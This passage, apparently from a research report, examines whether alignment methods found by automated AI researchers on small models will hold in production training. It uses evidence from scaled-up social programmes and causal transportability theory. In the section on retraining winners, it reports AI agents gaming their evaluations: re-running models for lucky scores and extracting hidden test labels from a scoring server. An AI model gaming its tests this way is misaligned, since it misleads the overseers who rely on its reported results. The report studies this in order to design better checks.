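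A programme can fail because a different organisation runs it, as happened in Kenya. Trials in several countries had raised pupils' test scores by hiring extra teachers on short contracts, outside the civil service and at lower pay. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues tested the idea in 192 Kenyan state primary schools (*Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, 2018). They randomly assigned 64 schools to get a contract teacher through the charity World Vision, 64 to get one through the government, and 64 to get none.

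The charity World Vision and the government offered teachers identical contracts. World Vision's teachers raised test scores by about 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. The government's teachers had no detectable effect. Differences in the teachers' measured characteristics explain little of the gap.

Bold and colleagues suspect that politics and weak administration were to blame. During the trial, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide, and the national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs and union wages for them. Teachers on government contracts may have stopped believing that their jobs depended on their performance. They also waited longer for their pay, and test scores improved less where the delays were longer. The evidence for these causes is more tentative than the main result.

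*Identification and evaluation of risk of generalizability biases*, a review of pilot studies and larger trials, gives examples of childhood obesity programmes whose effects shrank or vanished once research staff no longer delivered them. An AAR's method would go through a similar handover if a production team rebuilt it for the company's own training system. The team might leave out a component or give the method less attention than its inventors did.

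Sometimes a programme fails at scale because it is barely implemented. After a trial in Tennessee found that small classes raised test scores, the state gave its poorest districts money to reduce class sizes. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues report that the average class shrank only from 26 pupils to 25, and scores did not improve. Because class sizes barely changed, this result is not evidence against small classes. The April trial on Claude Sonnet 4 has the same problem, since the method hardly changed the labels.

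The political part of the Kenyan case has no obvious equivalent in model training. Career concerns don't affect a training program, which does the same thing for a production team as for a researcher if nobody changes the code or the setting. But the design of the experiment is worth copying. Bold and colleagues varied who managed the teachers and kept the contract the same, whereas Wen and colleagues changed the model, data and training system together. A company could run an AAR's method on one small model with one dataset, first with the AAR's own code and then with the production system. Any difference beyond the noise would come from the handover.

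Researchers disagree about how closely a larger programme should follow the original. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues recommend listing the components that nobody may drop, explaining to staff why the programme works, and keeping the original scientist involved. *The dynamic sustainability framework* warns against settling on a final design too early. Its example is a national anti-smoking project in which experts wrote a manual of several hundred pages and handed it to local staff.

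The evidence from AI gives some support both to following a method exactly and to adapting it. Small departures from a method can remove what made it work, but the discoveries from Auto-Research Arena held up better in longer runs after an agent had adapted them. To adapt a method safely, a production team needs to know which parts produce the gain. Researchers could find this out by removing the parts one at a time before they hand the method over.

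### From 64 children to 67,000

The best-known home-visiting programme in a developing country began in Kingston, Jamaica, in 1986. Community health workers visited malnourished young children every week for two years and showed their mothers how to help them learn through play. The visits raised the children's cognitive development by about 0.85 standard deviations (Araujo, Dormal and colleagues, 2021, *Visitas domiciliarias a escala y desarrollo infantil*). About 20 years later, those who had received the visits were earning 25% more than those who had not.

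Researchers adapted the programme for about 720 families in Colombia, and it had an effect of about 0.18 standard deviations. Peru then built a national version that was visiting over 67,000 children within three years. Araujo and colleagues compared districts that the government had randomly assigned to get the programme early or late, and found an effect of 0.10 standard deviations. A third of the families in the early districts never received a visit. If the programme did nothing for them, the effect on the families it reached was about 0.15.

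Luck probably doesn't explain the large effect in Jamaica. McKenzie, in the World Bank's *Threats and opportunities in taking promising results to scale*, reports three other Jamaican trials of similar size, with effects of 0.94, 1.1 and 0.28, though the last was not statistically significant. Poverty doesn't seem to fully explain it either, since versions in Bangladesh and India reached children at least as disadvantaged and had much smaller effects.

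The amount of treatment also fell. In Colombia, 97% of families took part and received 81% of the planned visits, or about 79% of the full dose. In Peru, families received 32% of the full dose. If the effect were proportional to the dose, Colombia's effect of 0.18 would fall to about 0.07 in Peru, slightly less than the 0.10 that Araujo and colleagues found. Missed visits could therefore account for the whole decline between the two countries.

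Missed visits can't account for the much larger decline from Jamaica to Colombia. Even if every Jamaican family had received every visit, 79% of the 0.85 effect there would still be 0.67. Closer supervision in Jamaica is a plausible reason, and the scale used there to measure development may have been more sensitive to the programme. McKenzie adds that larger samples tend to be more varied, which makes the same absolute gain smaller in standard deviations.

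Alignment methods also have a dose, which is the share of the training mixture that their data makes up. In the August study, an AAR's data made up almost all of the last half hour of training. In production, the same 2,400 examples could be a tiny part of the mixture, and the model might barely respond to them. A company can at least control the dose exactly, which Peru's government could not do. It could train versions of a small model with the examples making up 1%, 5% and 20% of the mixture, and see how quickly the effect fades as the share falls.

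### Spillovers and costs

A programme can affect people outside it. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues cite a preschool trial in which untreated children with many treated neighbours gained more than half a standard deviation in cognitive scores. Comparing treated with untreated children therefore understated the programme's benefit.

AI experiments are largely free of this problem, because training one copy of a model has no effect on another copy. The nearest equivalents come after release, when people respond to the new model. If a company blocks one kind of jailbreak, attackers will look for another, and a fixed benchmark won't include the new ones they find. Methods can also interfere with each other when combined in one model, but that is a different problem, and researchers can test for it before release.

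A programme can become more or less cost-effective as it expands. When California reduced class sizes, inexperienced teachers reduced the benefit. By contrast, a programme to improve behaviour in schools became cheaper per school as states built up their own training staff. Either could happen with an alignment method. Engineers may need months to make it work in a production system, but a company pays for that once and spreads the cost over all the model's later conversations.

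A much smaller effect can still be worth having. Araujo and colleagues estimate that Peru's programme returned $5.40 in benefits for each dollar spent, despite having about an eighth of the effect seen in Jamaica. Nudges cost almost nothing per person, so an effect of 1.4 points may also be a good return.

### Effects that held or grew

Large social programmes have a better record than the sociologist Peter Rossi suggested in his "Iron Law of Evaluation", under which the expected effect of any such programme is zero. Bold and colleagues cite mass deworming campaigns as proof that governments can successfully expand a programme that began in a small trial.

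Scaling up a programme can weaken some of its effects and strengthen others. *What is the 'voltage drop' when an effective health promoting intervention for older adults—Choose to Move (Phase 3)—is implemented at broad scale?* compares early and province-wide versions of a Canadian exercise programme. Among the older participants, the effect on physical activity was about the same in both versions. The effects on mobility and loneliness shrank, but the effect on social isolation grew. If an alignment method's effects changed this unevenly, a researcher who tracked only one behaviour could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

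Reviews of parenting programmes are less encouraging, though still mixed. *Towards a better understanding of real-world home-visiting programs* cites a finding that null results were twice as common for large programmes as for trials under favourable conditions. *Do Playful Parenting Programs Implemented at Scale Improve Caregiver Practices and Child Development?* reports small benefits in Peru and Chile, benefits for children in Vietnam, and none in Brazil. Only seven of the 13 programmes in the review that paper describes had completed an evaluation at scale, so the overall results could be better or worse than these suggest.

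Other programmes work only at scale. McKenzie's example is a recruitment platform for migrants, which is of little use until many employers and workers have joined, so a small pilot would make it look like a failure. Similarly, a search on small models can miss alignment methods that work only on larger ones.

The loss of effect at scale varies too much between programmes for one standard discount to fit them all. The average effect of nudges was 84% smaller in government than in journal studies, while the physical activity gains among older Canadians hardly changed when their programme expanded. *How Is Scale Incorporated Into the Economic Evaluation of Interventions to Prevent Obesity* describes an economic evaluation that simply assumed half of the trial effect would survive. Applying a single discount to every AAR result would be no better founded.

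### Option C

List proposes looking for likely failures in the first experiment instead of discovering them after a national launch. An ordinary trial compares no programme (A) with the programme under favourable conditions (B). "Option C" adds a version of the programme run under the conditions it will meet at scale.

Al-Ubaydli and List give the example of a preschool that List and colleagues opened in Chicago Heights. To test its curriculum, List's team recruited the kind of teachers who would normally apply to work in the district, rather than only outstanding ones, because thousands of schools could never all hire outstanding teachers. This gave the preschool a few excellent teachers and a realistic range of others. For the smart thermostat, Option C would have meant testing it with the settings that customers chose for themselves.

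Including a favourable version in the experiment alongside the realistic one makes a failure easier to interpret. Suppose an alignment method closes 60% of the headroom when it comes last in training (the favourable version) and 5% when other training follows (the realistic version). The idea works, and the researchers know to study the effect of later training next. If the method closes 5% in both versions, they should probably drop it. A trial with only the realistic version would show 5% in either case.

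For AARs, the equivalent of a realistic range of teachers would be a range of target models, including some that have already had thorough alignment training. The equivalent of the customers' thermostat settings would be a production team's actual data and training schedule. Researchers could change these one at a time, which would have made the Sonnet 4 result much easier to explain.

AI might also help to design such tests. Fatchen, List and Pagnotta used AI to suggest realistic variations for trials in early education (*Using AI to Generate Option C Scaling Ideas*). Researchers could also require an AAR to name, in the short paper it writes before training each method, the production condition most likely to make the method fail, and then include that condition in the experiment.

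Al-Ubaydli and List acknowledge that each experiment costs more under Option C, so a fixed budget covers fewer ideas. They also worry that funders of expensive trials will favour famous institutions. This imbalance between institutions could be worse in AI, because outside researchers can approximate production training with open models, but only the company that runs a production system can test a method in it.

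## When can an effect measured in one setting be carried to another?

When a social programme worked less well at scale, people usually learned why only after a second evaluation. Statisticians and philosophers have studied what researchers need to know to predict the effect in a new setting beforehand. Researchers can predict it even if it differs from the original effect, if they know which differences between the settings matter and can measure them.

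### Four types of validity

König and colleagues apply four types of validity from the social sciences to experiments on large AI models. In the table, β is the quantity an experiment estimates, such as the average difference in score between runs with and without a method, and β̂ is the estimate of β from a limited number of runs. As before, τ is the effect of a treatment a on an outcome y, ψ′ is the small recipe, and ψ is the production recipe. A prime on a or y marks a cheaper substitute.

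| Type of validity | What has to be true | How an AAR's result could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | β̂ ≈ β | The method came top of the leaderboard by luck |
| Internal | β = τ(a, y; ψ′) | The AAR tuned its method but not the baseline, and part of the gain comes from the tuning |
| External | τ(a, y; ψ′) = τ(a, y; ψ) | The gain is real on the small model but smaller in production |
| Construct | τ(a′, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ) and τ(a, y′; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ) | The benchmark doesn't measure the behaviour that people care about |

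Controlled experiments on small models usually have high internal validity because researchers can change one thing and keep the rest fixed. König and colleagues consider external validity the main threat to such experiments. Construct validity becomes the main threat when researchers also replace the treatment or the outcome with something that takes fewer resources. AAR studies typically use substitutes for the model, the treatment and the outcome.

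Privacy researchers often estimate how much private data a model leaks from its pretraining by fine-tuning it on such data several times, since repeating the pretraining would cost too much. König and colleagues argue that this substitute overstates the leak, because models typically forget what they saw early in a single pass of pretraining. An AAR that trains a model for half an hour just before the test could overstate the benefit of a fix in the same way.

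Small experiments, however many, can't establish external validity across model sizes, meaning that a result also holds for larger models. Two curves can agree for every model up to 7 billion parameters and diverge above that size, and results from smaller models can't show which curve is right. König and colleagues point out that a scaling law is usually a claim about external validity. DeepSeek LLM reports accurately predicting the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with a thousandth of the compute, but confirming the prediction required training the large model. Several other groups have found that scaling laws stop holding when the mix of pretraining data changes.

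### Selection diagrams

The external validity condition in the table requires the two effects to be equal, which is stricter than necessary. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, ask when researchers can calculate an effect in a new setting even though it differs from the one they measured. They complain that earlier writers mostly listed threats to generalisation, and they look for assumptions that would permit it. They call an effect transportable if researchers can determine it from experiments in the original setting and observational data from the new one.

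Their main example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply in New York, where people are older on average. The trial measured the effect separately for each age group. Suppose the treatment raises the recovery rate by 20 points in people under 50 and by 5 points in people 50 and over. If 70% of people in Los Angeles are under 50, the average effect there is 15.5 points. If 40% of New Yorkers are under 50, the effect in New York should be 11 points, provided people of the same age respond equally well in both cities.

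A selection diagram makes this last assumption explicit. The researcher draws an arrow from each cause to its effects, then adds nodes labelled S, with an arrow to every variable that might work differently in the two settings. Here S points at age. The researcher draws no arrow from S to recovery because they assume that people of the same age who get the same treatment recover equally often in both cities. If S pointed at every variable, the cities would have no mechanism in common, and the trial would be no help in New York.

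A set of variables Z accounts for the differences between the settings if, once we know a person's treatment and their values of Z, knowing their city doesn't help us predict their outcome. Pearl and Bareinboim call such a set S-admissible. To check whether Z is S-admissible, the researcher first deletes any arrows in the diagram that point at the treatment, because randomisation overrides whatever normally decides who gets treated. Z is S-admissible if Z and the treatment together block every remaining path from S to the outcome.

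### The transport formula

If Z is S-admissible and consists of things that researchers can observe before treatment, then

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

P is a probability in the setting of the experiment, and P* is a probability in the new setting. The outcome is y and the treatment is x. The expression do(x) means that someone sets the treatment to x, which is different from observing people who happened to choose it. P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of the outcome when cases of type z in the experiment receive x, and P*(z) is the share of cases in the new setting that are type z. Σ_z sums over all types. The left-hand side is the probability of the outcome if every case in the new setting received x. To get the effect of a method, researchers calculate this probability with and without the method, and subtract.

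Suppose a method uses a student model's predictions to correct a weak teacher's labels, as EM posterior labelling does. Let x be whether researchers use the method, z whether the student is confident about a comparison before training, and y whether the resulting label is correct. S, which marks where the two settings differ, points at z because a different model and different data will produce a different share of confident cases. The researchers assume that S doesn't point at y.

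| Student's opinion | Share in the proxy task | Share in production | Correct labels without the method | Correct labels with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 80% | 5% | 70% | 90% |
| Not confident | 20% | 95% | 70% | 70% |

With the method, the share of correct labels in the proxy task is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70%, or 86%. In production it is 0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 70%, or 71%. Without the method it is 70% in both, so the gain is 16 points in the proxy task and 1 point in production. The method still gains 20 points wherever the student is confident, but its overall effect is much smaller in production because such cases are rare there. The weak preference margins in the trial on Claude Sonnet 4 fit this pattern.

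Researchers could have made this forecast without training anything. They needed only the share of confident cases in production, which they could have estimated by prompting the production model with a sample of comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons, the margin of error on a share of 5% is about 1.4 percentage points.

The variables in Z must not change in response to the treatment. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, Z is a biological marker, such as cholesterol, that a drug alters on its way to affecting a disease. The weights then have to describe how common each level of the marker would be among people who take the drug. The student's confidence also changes once training starts, so in the label example z has to be the student's confidence before training.

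The calculation also leaves out how training on the labels affects the model. All the labels train one set of parameters, so correcting one label can change the model's answers to other questions. A 1-point gain in correct labels might improve the finished model by more or less than 1 point, and researchers need separate evidence to estimate that improvement.

### Where the formula breaks down

Researchers sometimes use a stand-in for the variable that matters because they haven't measured it. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that the Los Angeles trial recorded language proficiency, which is correlated with age, instead of age itself. A New Yorker at a given level of proficiency may be much older or younger than someone at the same level in Los Angeles. The effect at each level of proficiency can then differ between the cities, in which case reweighting by proficiency gives the wrong answer.

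The prediction in the label-correction example could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the records list the subject of each comparison but not the student's confidence. In the proxy task, half the comparisons are about mathematics and half are ordinary chat. The student is confident on 90% of the mathematics comparisons and 70% of the chat comparisons, so the method gains 18 points on mathematics and 14 on chat. Production has the same mix, so the formula predicts a gain of 16 points. But if the production student is confident on 5% of the comparisons in each subject, the gain is 1 point.

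The formula also fails if the settings differ in an important way that nobody listed. For example, the production student might be just as confident as the small one but wrong more often, so that the method loses 10 points on confident cases instead of gaining 20. If 80% of cases are confident, the formula predicts a gain of 16 points, but the true result is a loss of 8. The researchers left this difference, an arrow from S to y, out of the diagram. They could fix the formula by recording how often the student's confident opinions are right on each kind of comparison and adding that to Z.

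Finally, production may contain cases that the experiment never included, which statisticians call a failure of overlap. Suppose 30% of production comparisons come from long software tasks, the proxy task had none of these, and the method gains 16 points on the rest. The formula requires the gain on software tasks, which nobody has measured. If 70% of the labels on those tasks are correct without the method, the method could in principle raise that to 100% or lower it to zero. The overall effect could then be anything from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 20.

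### Why model size calls for extrapolation

Overlap usually fails completely for model size. A production run has one model size, so P*(z) is 1 for that size and 0 for every other, and the sum reduces to the result at production size. Researchers used small models because they couldn't afford to measure that result, and it can't be calculated by taking a weighted average of results at 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. They have to extrapolate, which means assuming something about how the effect changes as models grow. The same usually applies to the length of training.

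*A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) studies this problem for experiments run in several places. It distinguishes variables that differ between people in one place, such as age, from variables that are fixed for the whole place, such as local economic conditions. For an alignment method, the equivalent of a place is a model with its training recipe. Experiments in six places give only five independent comparisons between places, so they can separate the effects of at most five place-level variables, even if each effect is linear. Adding more people in each place makes each result more precise but provides no new comparison between places.

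Suppose a method gains 20 points on a small model with little earlier alignment training, and 14 points on a model one step larger with one step more of that training. The two changes together reduced the gain by 6 points, but we can't tell how much each contributed. We therefore can't predict the gain on a production model that is three steps larger than the first model and has one step more training.

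| Assumption about the 6 lost points | Predicted gain in production |
|---|---|
| All due to size | 2 points |
| All due to earlier training | 14 points |
| Any split in which neither change helps the method | 2 to 14 points |
| Each step of either kind can help or harm by up to 10 points | −6 to 22 points |

A third experiment, on a larger model with no extra alignment training, would separate the two causes, although the researchers would still have to assume that the trends are linear. The August study of ten alignment faults used two models for each fault, so it gives only one comparison.

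Boyarsky and colleagues tested their approach on seven experiments with microcredit (small loans to households), each in a different country. They hid one country's result and predicted it from the other six. Nine terms described the lending conditions, including interest rates, loan sizes and their interactions. The hidden effects in Bosnia and Morocco were almost the same, about 80 units of household revenue.

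The team first limited how much each term could matter, and then assumed that higher interest rates don't make access to credit more beneficial. With these assumptions, they still couldn't predict even the sign of the effect in either country. When they also assumed that squares and interactions matter no more than any of the direct effects, the range for Bosnia narrowed to between 37 and 127, which contains the true value. The range for Morocco was still −1,653 to 4,763.

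Even the Bosnian result was fragile. With sampling error included, the range was about −1,070 to 1,407, and leaving out any one of the six countries also made the sign uncertain. The results of six experiments barely predicted the result of a seventh, even though all of them tested much the same policy.

The two countries did differ in a way that could be measured without results from either. Boyarsky and colleagues calculated how much of each country's difference from the average of the other six was of a kind not found among those six. The share was 46% for Bosnia and 89% for Morocco. A company could make a similar calculation for its production recipe before running a trial, at least for the features it can quantify.

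### Predicting only the sign

A company may only need to know whether a method is likely to help at all. Political scientists have developed a way to test this that requires weaker assumptions. Researchers run the experiment in several deliberately varied settings and assume that the effect in the target setting lies between the smallest and largest effects in those settings. Under this assumption, if all of these effects are positive, the target effect must be positive too.

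If the method helps significantly in every setting, researchers don't need to correct for the number of tests. But one unlucky result can prevent the method from meeting this standard, so researchers can also ask whether it helps in at least r of K settings. They sort the p-values (the chance of a result at least this favourable if the method did nothing) from smallest to largest, and multiply the r-th by K − r + 1. If a corrected value is lower than the one before it, they use the earlier value instead. Suppose five models give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.30. The corrected values are 0.005, 0.016, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.30. There is good evidence that the method helps at least four of the five models, but not that it helps all five, and the production model could resemble the fifth.

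The assumption is about the range of effects, not model sizes, so the production model can be larger than any model in the tests. It is enough for one test to be harder on the method than production will be. Researchers could try to arrange this by taking a small model with few faults left and giving it a lot of unrelated training after the fix. Whether that is harder than production is a matter of judgement that small experiments can't settle.

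Predictions that an effect will carry over to another setting have a mixed record. The sign of the effect stayed the same for seven of the transformer modifications that Zhao and colleagues retested at a larger size, but it reversed for all six winning programs from Auto-Research Arena in longer runs. Slough and Tyson (2025) show that repeating studies does not in general reveal whether results hold elsewhere, and that comparing the signs of effects and comparing their magnitudes test different things.

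### Support factors

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright explains in causal terms why an average effect often fails to carry over. Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, writes the outcome for a person or other unit u as

Y(u) = a(u) + b(u)X(u) + W(u)

X is the policy, W is the contribution of other causes, and a is the part of the outcome that depends on neither. The coefficient b is how much the policy contributes for a given unit. A policy usually needs other things in place to work, which Cartwright calls support factors, and b depends on them. A randomised trial measures the average of b over whatever mix of support factors its participants had. It can show that a policy "works somewhere", but whether "it will work for us" depends on the mix in our own setting.

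A nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu taught mothers how to feed their children better and supplied extra food. Malnutrition fell significantly, and the World Bank's evaluators credited half to three-quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes. Bangladesh copied the programme. After six years, one assessment found that malnutrition was equally common in areas with and without the programme, although carers in the programme areas knew more about nutrition.

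Cartwright cites two explanations for the programme's failure in Bangladesh. Families often gave the child the project's food instead of the usual meal, which then went to someone else. The mothers it taught often didn't control what their children ate, because men did the shopping and, in many households, a mother-in-law ran the kitchen. Cartwright concludes that researchers had described the cause too concretely. Giving a child more food, and teaching the person who decides what the child eats, might well work in both countries. Supplying food to the household and teaching the mother achieved this in Tamil Nadu but not in Bangladesh.

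An AAR's code describes a cause very concretely. For example, the instruction "change the label when the student gives the other answer a high enough probability" worked for one student. The principle behind it, "rely more on whichever source is more likely to be right", should hold much more widely, but a production team that starts from the principle still has to find out which source that is for its own model and data.

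Cartwright also argues that people who adopt a policy should look for a mix of support factors in which the policy does the most good, rather than try to reproduce the trial's mix. The transport formula takes the production shares P*(z) as given, but a company can sometimes change them. For example, it could increase the share of confident cases by finding a better way to ask for the student's opinion.

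Rol and Cartwright (2012), in *Warranting the use of causal claims*, are more pessimistic. They expect external validity to be uncommon because the mix of support factors will be particular to each study. Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, think that external validity is too much to expect from a single trial, and that researchers should combine trials with other evidence to discover "why things work". The August study gives some reason to be less pessimistic about AI, because its gains persisted on larger models, though only modestly larger ones.

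### Does anyone know the right diagram?

All of this depends on knowing where two settings differ, and a sceptic can reasonably object that nobody knows this for a frontier training run. König and colleagues note that the data mix alone can have thousands of components. A researcher who draws an arrow from S to every variable that might differ would have to draw one to almost every variable, and the theory then permits no transfer. Leaving most of the arrows out would make the prediction rest on guesses, which can be wrong even when the data is good, as Allcott found with the Opower trials.

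Pearl and Bareinboim accept that people will often have only part of the knowledge they need. They reply that the analysis still shows what is missing and how much the conclusion depends on it. The strength of this reply depends on which part of training the diagram describes.

The diagram method works well for label correction. A program produces the new labels, so researchers can read its code to see what determines them and be nearly certain of the diagram for this step. Drawing it would show them that the first thing to measure is the student's margins on the production comparisons, which requires no training run.

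The reply is weaker for the effects of later training. Nobody can tell from code how a set of labels will affect a model's behaviour after weeks of further training, so the diagram for that step is mostly conjecture. Drawing it can still turn a vague disagreement into one that people can test. If one engineer thinks that later reinforcement learning changes the effect of a fix and another doesn't, they can at least check whether it does in a small model. But the diagram will omit any variable that neither of them has thought of.

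Researchers can also work with several diagrams at once. Boyarsky and colleagues recommend choosing the assumptions before the analysis, adding them one at a time, and reporting how each changes the range of possible effects. If a method's predicted gain stays positive under every plausible diagram, the company can pay for a trial without first knowing which diagram is right. If the sign changes between diagrams, the variable on which the diagrams differ is the one to measure next.

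## Which tests would justify using a finding in production?

A company could put an AAR's method through seven tests, roughly from cheapest to most expensive, and reject the method at the first clear failure. Researchers have proposed some of these tests, and the rest follow from the evidence on how gains disappear. The pass marks are suggestions, because the field has no agreed standard.

### Retrain the winner and use an untouched test

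The least demanding test is to retrain models with the leading methods, using new random seeds, and score them on questions not used in the search. This catches gains that came from a lucky training run or a lucky choice of questions. AARs sometimes look for such luck deliberately. Of the 39 cheating attempts that Chen and colleagues confirmed in the August study, 26 involved re-running the same model in the hope of a higher score, including the only one of the 39 to reach a leaderboard's top three.

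The AARs must also be unable to check answers to the new questions. In the April study, AARs extracted hidden labels from the scoring server. They picked the five test questions they were least sure of, submitted both possible answers to each with everything else unchanged, and saw which answer raised the score. Scoring each method once, after the search has ended, prevents this.

Wen and colleagues recommend testing on data that the search never used. The winner's curse is a reason to test with new seeds too, since a method chosen for its high score may have scored well partly by luck. Chen and colleagues trained each human researcher's idea with three seeds, but they don't report retraining the AARs' ten winners. Retraining the top five methods for one fault five times each would take about 12.5 processor-hours, a sixth of what the original 150 runs took. A method could pass if its average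 gain over the new runs is clearly above zero and at least half its leaderboard gain.

### Search on several benchmarks, then test on new datasets

A method that still works after retraining can depend on one dataset. To address this, Wen and colleagues at Anthropic advise using several domains and datasets during the search and entirely new ones afterwards. Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, advise optimising for as many benchmarks as possible.

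At least one of the new tests should measure the behaviour in a different way, such as by auditing it in long conversations. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post about three case studies at Arcadia Impact, reports that the scores agents optimise often miss the spirit of an alignment task. Tests on more datasets could miss it too if they are scored the same way.

A reasonable standard for passing is that the method clearly improves results on most of the new datasets and clearly worsens them on none. The April method that improved results on mathematics but worsened them on code would fail, unless the company planned to use it only for mathematics.

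### Give the baseline the same effort

Part of a gain may come from tuning the method more carefully than the baseline, or from starting with a model that has had little alignment training. Researchers can test for the second by starting from a small model that has already had the company's usual training against the fault. To test for the first, they can give the baseline as many attempts as the AARs made. If the AARs tried 150 methods, the baseline should get 150 attempts, so that it also has the same number of chances to score well by luck.

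Wang and colleagues argue for equal tuning because companies retune the settings for whichever dataset they choose. In their experiments, rankings depended most on the learning rate and were fairly stable when other settings changed, so a small tuning budget should go to the learning rate first. The requirement for a production-strength baseline is an inference from the fact that a method can improve a model less when few faults remain.

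A method passes if it still beats the tuned baseline on the untouched test by enough to matter. If ordinary fine-tuning on good answers does equally well, the company should use that instead.

### Measure what the method relies on

If Wen and colleagues are right that a method transfers only where the structure it exploits is present, researchers should name that structure and measure it in the production model before training. The measurement takes little compute but requires access to that model.

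The method that won against deception in August relies on the model knowing a fact and then contradicting it under pressure. One of the human researchers who proposed ideas for the study described a procedure that could measure this. Testers ask the model about 1,000 short science questions in two or three neutral wordings, collect about five answers to each, and keep the facts that the model gets right nearly every time. They then add pressure, such as a claim that everyone believes otherwise, and record which of those facts the model contradicts.

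Suppose the method prevents 60% of these contradictions. If a small model contradicts itself on 40% of the facts, the method lowers that rate by 24 percentage points. If the production model contradicts itself on 2%, the method lowers the rate by only 1.2 points, as the transport formula would predict. The method passes if the predicted reduction is larger than the smallest reduction for which the company would implement it.

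### Repeat at three or more sizes

Two model sizes can show that a gain is shrinking, but checking whether the trend is steady requires a third. Lourie and colleagues recommend a few widely separated sizes rather than many similar ones. They fit the trend on two and check it on a third. Three sizes are enough for a straight line, but a curve that levels off needs more.

Suppose a method gains 12 points at 1 billion parameters, 9 at 4 billion and 6 at 16 billion. The gain falls by 3 points with each fourfold increase in size, so the forecast for 64 billion is a gain of 3 points. If each measured gain has a standard error of 1 point, the 95% interval for that forecast runs from about 0 to 6. At 256 billion, the forecast is zero, and the 95% interval extends more than 4 points on either side.

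A finding passes only if the result on the largest model tested matches the forecast from the smaller ones, and the forecast for the production model stays clearly above zero. Lourie and colleagues successfully extrapolated loss over about a tenfold increase in model size but found longer extrapolations unreliable. They also warn that their approach suits cases where the model changes but the data stays fixed. Many AAR methods change the data, so the trend should track the behaviour itself rather than loss.

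Safdar and Saadeldin suggest a related rule for the search, which is that agents should recheck earlier decisions whenever the scale changes.

### Run the later training stages

The August study didn't test whether a gain survives later reinforcement learning. To test this, researchers can take two copies of a model, apply the method to one, put both through the later stages, and compare them at several points. Without the untreated copy, they couldn't tell whether the method's effect had faded or the later training had caused changes that it would cause in any model.

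The later training will usually be much shorter than in production, so how the gain changes over time matters as well as its final size. If the gap between the copies goes from 18 points to 12, 9 and 8, the gain seems to be levelling off. If it goes from 18 to 12, 6 and 1, the gain will probably be gone by the end of a longer run. The method passes if the gain is still useful at the end and shows no sign of continuing to decline. Adding a third copy that gets the method last, similar to List's Option C, shows whether a failure comes from the later training or from the method itself.

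### Run a large enough production trial

Only a trial in the production system can catch a problem that nobody thought to test for. Before the trial, the company should commit to one version of the method and decide on the smallest gain worth having. The method passes if the estimated gain is at least that large and its 95% interval lies above zero. It fails if the whole interval lies below the smallest worthwhile gain. Any other result is inconclusive.

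Small gains need very large trials. Suppose the two models answer separate sets of yes-or-no questions and get shares p₁ and p₂ right. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

questions. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the significance level and 0.84 the chance of detection. For a rise from 50% to 51%, n is about 39,000. Halving the gain makes the trial four times as large.

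The questions also have to be independent. Ten versions of one question with the names changed provide little more information than one. Chen and colleagues accounted for this in their minimum benchmark size by counting the underlying scenarios in sets built from templates.

Giving both models the same questions makes the trial much smaller, because a question that is easy or hard for both no longer adds noise. Only questions that exactly one model gets right affect the comparison. If their share is D and the gain is d, the number of questions is about

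n = 7.85 × (D − d²) / d²

| Gain to detect, from 50% | Separate questions for each model | Same questions, one model right on 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,600 | 310 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 2,000 |
| 1 point | 39,000 | 7,800 |
| 0.5 points | 157,000 | 31,000 |

The saving from pairing depends on how similar the two models' answers are. If their answers were unrelated, exactly one would be right on half the questions and pairing would save nothing. By the unpaired formula, a benchmark of 200 questions, about the average in the August study, can reliably detect only gains of about 14 points or more.

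Adding more questions makes each training run's score more precise but doesn't reduce the variation between runs. If the true scores of runs of the same recipe have standard deviation s, detecting a difference of d between two versions takes about 7.85 × 2s² / d² runs of each, even with unlimited questions.

| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per version for a 1-point gain | Runs per version for a 0.5-point gain |
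|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 points | 4 | 16 |
| 1 point | 16 | 63 |

These numbers are correct only if researchers already know s. If they have to estimate it from the same few runs, they need one or two more. If s is 0.2 points, as Zhao and colleagues measured for pretraining at 1.2 billion parameters, researchers could detect a 1-point gain with one production run of each version. Behaviour after reinforcement learning may vary more, so a company should measure the variation on smaller models before deciding how many production runs to pay for.

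### How the April and August methods do

| Test | April: EM posterior labelling | April: best method on new tasks | August: ten winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| New seeds and an untouched test | Not tested | Not tested | Passed on an untouched benchmark, no new seeds reported |
| Several benchmarks, then new datasets | Unclear | Passed on new datasets after a search on one task | Passed |
| Equally tuned, production-strength baseline | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
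| Condition measured in the target | Failed | Not tested | Not tested |
| Three or more sizes | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested (two sizes) |
| Later training stages | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Large enough production trial | Inconclusive | Not tested | Not tested |

It is unclear whether EM posterior labelling works on new datasets, because it may have been the unnamed method that failed on code. Its production trial was inconclusive because the 0.5-point gain was within the noise. Detecting a gain that small would have taken about 31,000 questions, even if both models answered the same questions and disagreed on only 10% of them.

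The missing seeds matter less than they appear to in the table, because the researchers trained each August method again on a larger model and April's best method again on mathematics and code. One lucky run on the original model and data can't explain the gains in those later runs. The Opus 4.8 trial doesn't count as a production test of the August winners, because the agent searched for a new dataset on that model.

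### Could judgement replace the tests?

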